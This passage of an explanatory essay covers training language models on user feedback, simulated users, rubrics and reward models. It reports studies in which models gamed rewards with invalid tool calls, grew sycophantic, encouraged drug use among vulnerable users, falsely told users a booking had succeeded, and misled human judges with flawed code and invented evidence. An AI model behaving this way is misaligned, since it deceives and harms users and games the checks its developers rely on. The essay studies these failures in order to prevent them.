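so the model does best by staying silent whenever the chance is below 25 per cent. The Tab model that Cursor trained in this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had far fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, carries out whole tasks, so its reward is more complicated. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it on benchmarks and releases it if the results hold up. The short cycle keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour.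 Older data would make training more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps. In the live test that found slightly more lasting edits and fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, Composer 1.5's response time also fell by 10.3 per cent.

During this training, the model learned two ways to avoid penalties. One was to make invalid tool calls, which Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. For example, if success earned 1 point and failure -1, a task with a 20 per cent chance of success would earn -0.6 points on average, while an invalid call carried no penalty. Cursor solved this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

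The model also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is vague, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many, and the model edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function. Cursor had not intended to give Composer ways to avoid penalties. Tab's reward deliberately gives zero when the model makes no suggestion, but any suggestion with a better than 25 per cent chance of acceptance has a higher expected reward.

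### How agreement earns a higher score

A modest preference for agreeable answers in the reward can greatly change a model's behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses prompts in which the user states a false belief. Suppose a model agrees with such a belief 20 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. If the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength β = 1, training raises agreement to 40 per cent. With β = 0.5, agreement rises to 65 per cent. But if the model was confident in the facts and initially agreed only 1 per cent of the time, training with β = 1 would leave agreement below 3 per cent.

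The one-point gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Even if raters prefer the agreeing answer in most of these, the reward model may still score correction higher. Say raters choose the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth. The Bradley–Terry model converts these percentages to score gaps of 0.2 and -4.6. The average gap is about -0.28, so correction scores higher overall. Raters' firm rejection of a few serious falsehoods can therefore outweigh a widespread mild preference for agreement.

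To measure the bias, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers sampled more answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Preference training can therefore make a model more sycophantic on a large minority of questions even as it becomes more truthful on most.

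Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. They have not tested this, but heart and thumbs ratings in a chatbot come from the people who wrote the prompts. Greater capability may not help. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the greater sycophancy of larger models to their skill at inferring what the user believes.

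The analysis also provides a remedy: subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 20 per cent. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to tell that the belief is false and that the answer endorses it, which is much easier for a date or a calculation than for a business plan.

### When few people react

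Meta's hearts came from a small and unusual sample of conversations, often about emotional connection with the AI, recommendations or personal writing. A missing heart could mean that the user disliked the reply, but most users never leave one. Differences in how many hearts each topic attracts cancel out during training, because the policy's replies compete only with other replies to the same prompt. Han and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained on separate yes-or-no ratings can rank two answers to the same prompt. On an existing dataset, such a model was only about 3 per cent less accurate than one trained on direct comparisons. But users who never leave hearts and would prefer a plainer style still get the cheerful replies.

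A small group of users can also teach a model to treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the small language model Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. When 98 per cent of users rewarded sound advice and 2 per cent rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage the 2 per cent and give everyone else sound advice. It recognised the vulnerable users from details in their descriptions, even when the text did not call them gullible.

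Averages don't reveal this well. If approval among the 2 per cent rose from 50 to 90 per cent and nobody else's changed, total approval would rise by 0.8 points and the new model would look like an improvement in a live test. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem, as the model scored about the same on them as before training. Real users may give weaker clues about themselves than the simulated ones did, although a chatbot with a memory of past conversations could have more information about them.

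### Changing the judge's mind

In another of these simulated settings, a travel assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often failed to catch this. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 per cent of the data.

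Byrnes argues that an agent can raise its reward by influencing its user. The argument mainly concerns powerful future systems, but these conversations were only one or two turns long and the model was weak even for 2024. Training reinforced whichever replies earned good ratings, so the model didn't need to plan ahead.

The evidence from real people is milder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied judges who only had to decide whether an answer was correct. In a pilot study for the programming part, people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers trained a model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers checked the students'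 verdicts against the benchmark's full set of about 34 tests per problem.

After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The wrong programs had become harder to read, and many passed every test the students thought of, though one of these passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The students had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

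In a second task, the model answered questions about long passages and was trained with a reward model based on people's judgments. After training, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted within three minutes rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The model had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. In the programming task, however, the reward came from automatic tests, so tests that check too little can cause the same problem as hurried judges.

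### Asking again after the outcome

Users who rate a conversation as soon as it ends are usually judging the advice before they know how it will turn out, so a model can improve its ratings by raising their expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that advises shoppers about products whose features only the chatbot can see. When they trained it on ratings given immediately after the conversation, its ratings rose while the value of the purchases fell. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely said that two televisions had it. The researchers trained a second chatbot on ratings that shoppers gave after finding out whether the product met their requirement.

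They then tested both chatbots with 200 people. Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored -1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 scored 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
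| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings, but people who used the first one did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Ratings given after the outcome are harder to manipulate because a television's resolution doesn't depend on how the chatbot describes it. During training, language models played the shoppers and simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation creates no incentive to exaggerate, provided the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

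This solution depends on people discovering the outcome. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed conversations with Anthropic's Claude, including more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that could have given the user false beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was far below average where users had acted on Claude's advice and then regretted it, for example after sending a partner a message that Claude had written. Where users had adopted false beliefs, however, the share was still above average. Most of these users still held those beliefs, so they had nothing to complain about.

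Fewer than one conversation in a thousand posed a severe risk of false beliefs. A language model sorted the conversations and made mistakes, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts written to invite risky replies, choosing the answer it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were. The preference model was less biased than the raw thumbs ratings, but it did little to prevent risky replies.

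### Checking people's approval against the facts

Tests can show when people have approved something false, just as human feedback can show what a test leaves out. Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment, rewarding the model for passing the full set of tests instead of the two simplest. Its programs were correct more often, and the wrong ones misled the students much less. The students' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program worked. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers to the reading questions, they removed the incentive to mislead people and accuracy improved, but the explanations were generally unconvincing, and judges often answered that they were unsure.

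The same principle would help the travel assistant. The airline's records show whether a ticket exists, so a program could cancel the reward for a thumbs-up whenever the assistant reported a booking that did not exist. Users' ratings would then count only for replies that agree with the records. This check would not stop an assistant that talks people out of travelling, because no record contradicts it. Asking users some weeks later whether they were glad to have stayed at home might reveal some of these cases.

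Sycophancy about facts is also partly testable. A program can ask the model questions with known answers twice, once plainly and once with a remark such as "I think the answer is Sydney", and count how often the remark changes a correct answer. Running this test before every release could catch a general shift like the one in GPT-4o, at least where the flattery extends to facts. A model that flatters only 2 per cent of users would pass unless some test prompts resembled those users' prompts. There is no answer key for judging a poem, so a person still has to notice when the model praises a bad one.

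### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but argue that it also makes cheating easier to detect. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users trying to get something done will object if the model doesn't help, so each attempt to cheat becomes a "bug report". They add that the reward must truly capture what users want for this to work.

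The GPT-4o case supports only part of this argument. Real users did help expose the problem, which OpenAI recognised within two days of the full release by watching early use and internal signals, including user feedback. But users in the earlier live test had liked the sycophantic version, and OpenAI released it because they did. If OpenAI had retrained the model every five hours on thumbs ratings alone, the replies people liked would probably have become more common. The only warning before release came from expert testers, whose impressions were not part of the reward.

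Cursor's own examples support the same conclusion. Cursor caught the excess of clarifying questions through monitoring, as the model made fewer and fewer edits, and it does not mention complaints. Meta found the goodbyes by reading replies and counting how often a word appeared, while hearts were still increasing. In both cases the rewarded signal did not reveal the fault, and staff found it through other evidence.

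Cursor's argument is stronger for code than for conversation. A programmer who accepts a bad edit may soon see an error message, a failed test or an objection from a colleague, and can then undo the edit. Someone who is told that a reckless plan is brilliant gets no such warning, and may give a thumbs-up before trying it. Even in programming, Cursor usually receives its feedback within an hour, and some faults take longer to appear. Users can keep code with a security hole for months, and during that time it still counts as a success.

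Cursor expects the timing of feedback to change as its agents take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours. Feedback would be rarer, but each reaction would concern a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Users would still react before seeing how the work performs over time, so a later check on whether the code was kept, or whether the shop charged the right tax, would add information that the first reaction could not.

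## Can a model of the user replace the user's own feedback?

Sun and colleagues trained their question-asking agent for 200 steps on batches of 64, or at least 12,800 user sessions. Hiring people for those sessions would have cost at least $64,000 at the $5 a session they paid participants in their user study, so they used a language model to play the user. How well such a substitute works depends on how closely it resembles people and how much training exploits the differences.

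### Simulated users, AI judges and predictors

A *simulated user* converses with the agent, and a rule or model then scores the conversation. In Sun's set-up, simple rules scored 6 of the 20 user preferences, for example by counting questions, and the simulator graded the other 14 against written criteria. Other developers have a separate model score the conversation. People still supply the original bug reports, write the simulator's instructions, and sometimes provide recorded conversations for the simulator to learn from. The risk is that the agent adapts to habits of the simulator that people don't share.

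An *AI judge* scores an output against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that prompt. For the tax bug, the criteria might be that the patch deletes the duplicate line and leaves unrelated files alone, and the reward could be the share of criteria met. People can write the criteria themselves or help a language model draft them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that rubrics drafted with access to a reference answer matched human preferences better than those drafted without one. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses pairs of answers where the preferred one is known to train both the model that writes the rubric and the judge that applies it. The score can be wrong if criteria are missing or wrongly weighted, or if the judge misreads the output.

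A *predictor* is a reward model trained on past human reactions, such as comparisons, stars or hearts. Those reactions come from whoever happened to respond or from people the company hired, so its predictions reflect their tastes and mistakes. It must also predict reactions to outputs unlike any they rated. Its predictions can be poor even for ordinary work, as they were when PULSE predicted coding users' star ratings.

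### Simulated customers are too easy to deal with

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the largest direct test of simulated users on agent tasks, reported in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They asked 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8 per cent.

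The simulated customers gave the agent complete information early and seldom got angry. The table compares people with GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages (%) | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite wording | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index, from 0 to 100, of how closely simulated users match real ones. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at playing users. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people did worse, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2, apparently because they had trouble following the instructions for a complicated task.

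The simulated ratings were also too high. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for human-likeness and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again. τ-bench's automatic check would not have corrected this, because it often disagreed with people too. People judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33 per cent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of that disagreement may come from people's mistakes, since a customer can't see the company's database, and some may come from known faults in some of the benchmark's tasks.

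The participants were also acting, and someone told to book a flight has no reason to lose interest in it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of them. Chen gave a simulator the parent's profile and a real conversation up to some point, asked it for the parent's next message, and had a language model classify that message and the real one. Among parents who never paid, 25.1 per cent of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. For example, when a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulator's message asked about the price.

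After a sales pitch, 75 per cent of simulated customers' messages showed them considering the purchase, compared with 45 per cent of real customers' messages. An agent trained with the simulated customers and rewarded for such replies would mistakenly learn to pitch more.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored, curt or impatient. Its average bias almost disappeared, but it now resisted too little when simulating parents who never paid and too much when simulating those who did. Chen concludes that prompting only moves the error. That seems too harsh, because the simulator saw only the conversation so far. Even a perfect forecaster with only that information would overestimate the interest of people who later leave and underestimate the interest of those who later buy. Chen's evidence also covers a single service, and no person checked the classifications. Prompting worked less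 well for Zhou and colleagues. When they rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to include their findings about human behaviour, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

### Which simulators help real users

A simulator can be unrealistic and still teach something useful, so the more important test is whether people prefer the agent it trains. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy trained with. One simulator was a standard language model prompted to act as a user. The other was the same model further trained on the user messages in WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Two AI judges scored every simulated conversation, and the average of their scores was the reward.

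Afterwards, 283 people used two of the assistants side by side to work on a blog post, a story or a personal statement, and chose the better reply at each turn.

| Assistant | Judges' score with role-playing user (0–100) | Judges' score with user trained on real chats (0–100) | People preferring it to the untrained assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6 |
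| Trained with user trained on real chats | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1 |

The role-playing user raised its assistant's score by 20 points, but people saw no improvement. The simulator trained on real conversations produced a modest but real gain, with a 95 per cent interval of 54.3 to 61.8 per cent for people's preference. On a separate benchmark of real requests, its advantage was largest in creative writing, role play and editing. It had no clear advantage in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on the conversation.

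Sun's agent pleased real programmers more than its starting model did, although its simulated user was also a role-playing model. The results may differ because the two simulators had to do different things. Sun's mostly had to look up facts in a bug report and enforce stated preferences, and a separate reward covered the task itself. Suh's had to react to story drafts as a reader would, which is much harder to write instructions for.

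### Will better models close the gap?

Engineers at Cursor doubt that simulation can replace users. Jackson and colleagues write, "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." A copy of a software project in a sandbox runs the same tests as the original and gets the same results. But a developer's reply depends on deadlines, half-formed plans and patience, which aren't recorded in the project's files. Cursor therefore trains partly on live use, which avoids the simulator's errors, although what users do can still be misinterpreted.

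Researchers who build simulators reply that simulators are improving quickly when they learn from people. In Suh's experiments, enlarging a simulator trained on real chats from 7 to 32 billion parameters produced a significantly better assistant, raising the share of benchmark criteria it met from 60.7 to 64.8 per cent. Using a larger role-playing model did not produce a significant improvement. Greater capability therefore seems to help when the simulator learns from human data.

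*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) trained a user simulator on human conversations and on users' own accounts of why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. The simulator was also taught 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify a request. Agents trained with it scored higher with all nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, averaging 29.5 points compared with 26.1. But transfer was tested only with simulated users, and Suh's table shows that a high score with one simulator can be a poor guide to how an agent performs with people.

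Phan and colleagues also report that recent leading models, when they play the user, are still easier for an agent to serve than people are. On τ-bench, an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82 to 84 per cent of the time with these simulated users, against 63.6 per cent with people. Zhou and colleagues had already measured the same 63.6 per cent with people, but for an agent running on the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from the better agent.

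A simulator can also rate replies. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained models on WildChat to write a private assessment of each reply, with a rating from 1 to 5, before writing the user's next message. Using these ratings as the reward worked about as well as using a separate AI judge and cut the computation for training by more than half. However, the WildChat users had left no such ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations. This kind of reward therefore depends on another model's opinion of how real users felt, based on what they wrote. Gemini found praise in only 1.3 per cent of users' turns and criticism in 14 per cent. On new conversations, the largest simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with Gemini's, little better than the 0.42 of a model of the same size that was given suitable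 instructions but not trained for the task.

### Written criteria or learned preferences

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a rubric with a predictor for *harm recovery*, the task of repairing damage an agent has already done. In one scenario, an agent has posted a file of confidential employee data in a public channel. It could simply delete the message, or it could also check who has access and tell the people affected.

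Li and colleagues asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. From the 40 explanations, the researchers drew up a rubric of eight criteria, including speed, focus, side effects and respect for the user's wishes. Another 230 people used the rubric to compare plans, which gave 1,130 labelled pairs. For each of 50 test scenarios, a model wrote ten plans. In one version of the system, GPT-4.1 used the rubric to pick a plan, and in the other, a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on the 1,130 pairs, picked it. People compared the resulting recoveries with each other and with those of an agent that had no such help, and GPT-4.1 judged them separately.

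| Estimated chance of winning (%) | People judging | GPT-4.1 judging |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric against no help | 61 | 75 |
| Reward model against no help | 67 | 67 |
| Reward model against rubric | 57 | 40 |

On a scale like the one for chess ratings, people rated the agent 75 points higher with the rubric and 120 points higher with the reward model than without either. Both improvements are statistically significant, but the 45-point difference between them is within the margin of error, so the study doesn't establish that learned preferences work better than written criteria. It shows that a tiny model trained on about a thousand human comparisons can at least match a far larger model that has a rubric. The rubric required much less human feedback, only 40 comparisons with explanations.

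The AI judge, GPT-4.1, ranked the two systems in the opposite order from people. It had also picked the plans for the rubric version, so it may have favored results that matched its own earlier choices. A developer who relied on this judge alone would have chosen the system that people liked slightly less.

People often disagreed with each other. On pairs that two annotators rated, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values. If they are right, a single rubric or predictor will choose wrongly for many users, however accurately it reflects the average.

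Studies of other tasks have mixed results. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained models to write rubrics for judging research reports. When an AI judge supplied the reward, the rubrics identified the report people preferred about 61 per cent of the time. Using human preferences as the reward raised this to about 65 per cent, and combining the two added less than one percentage point more. By contrast, *Open Rubric System* (2026) found that its rubric-based judgments agreed with people more often than strong reward models did on standard benchmarks. The two results are compatible because a rubric can itself reflect human preferences, and how recently and directly people shaped it matters more than whether a rubric is used.

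### Outputs selected to please the predictor

Those benchmarks use answers that were not optimised against the judge being tested, as they would be in training. Suppose a predictor agrees with people about 999 of every 1,000 replies that an assistant normally writes, and gives them all about the same score. The remaining reply falsely claims that every test passed, and the predictor scores it 5 points higher. A check on 100 ordinary replies would probably miss the fault.

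If the assistant writes ten replies and sends the one with the highest score, it sends the false announcement about 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 replies, it does so 63 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning can have a stronger effect. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the false announcement rises from 0.1 per cent of replies to 13 per cent at penalty strength β = 1, and to 96 per cent at β = 0.5. The predictor is still as accurate as before on the replies it was tested on, but the assistant hardly writes them any more.

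Li and colleagues' systems only chose among ten plans, which puts little optimization pressure on the reward model, so their results don't show that it would stay reliable if a system were trained on it. Meta's heart predictor also looked reliable until a chatbot trained on it began to say goodbye too often. Suh's study suggests that simulated users are open to the same problem, since the 20-point gain did not impress real people.

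Rubrics offer some protection, because a person can read the criteria and spot what is missing, but a policy can still learn to satisfy their wording. Longer answers, for instance, are more likely to mention what a criterion requires. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of reward hacking with rubrics, deducted up to half a point during training from answers longer than 4,096 tokens.

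### When to go back to people

A model of the user is good enough when the user mainly supplies facts that are already written down. For example, a simulated developer with the full bug report can teach an agent to ask which orders are affected, while tests check whether the fix works. AI judges work well for explicit criteria that are easy to check, such as whether a patch changes unrelated files. Simulators are also useful for comparing many versions of an agent cheaply. For claims about real users, Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, with easy and hard ones from every domain, and reporting whether the agents still rank in the same order.

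Fresh human feedback matters most for judgments of taste, for decisions such as whether to buy or give up, and for users who differ from the average. It is also needed whenever training has changed the policy substantially, because old ratings provide little information about new behaviour. Developers can then show people a random sample of the current policy's outputs, along with some of the highest-scoring ones, where a predictor's errors are concentrated.

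The random sample can be small and still reveal a serious failure. Suppose simulated approval rises from 60 to 80 per cent during training, but 200 real users approve of only 60 per cent of the outputs. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the 20-point gap is too large to put down to sampling error. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 2,000 ratings, which give a margin of about 2 points.

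The new ratings can go into the predictor's training data, and people's complaints can become new criteria in the rubric. For simulated users, Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes. They also suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and continuing them for only a few turns, so the simulator has less time to drift from how people behave. Zhou and colleagues add that the conversations used to improve a simulator should be separate from those used to test it. Otherwise, the simulator may have learned only to imitate the people in the test.
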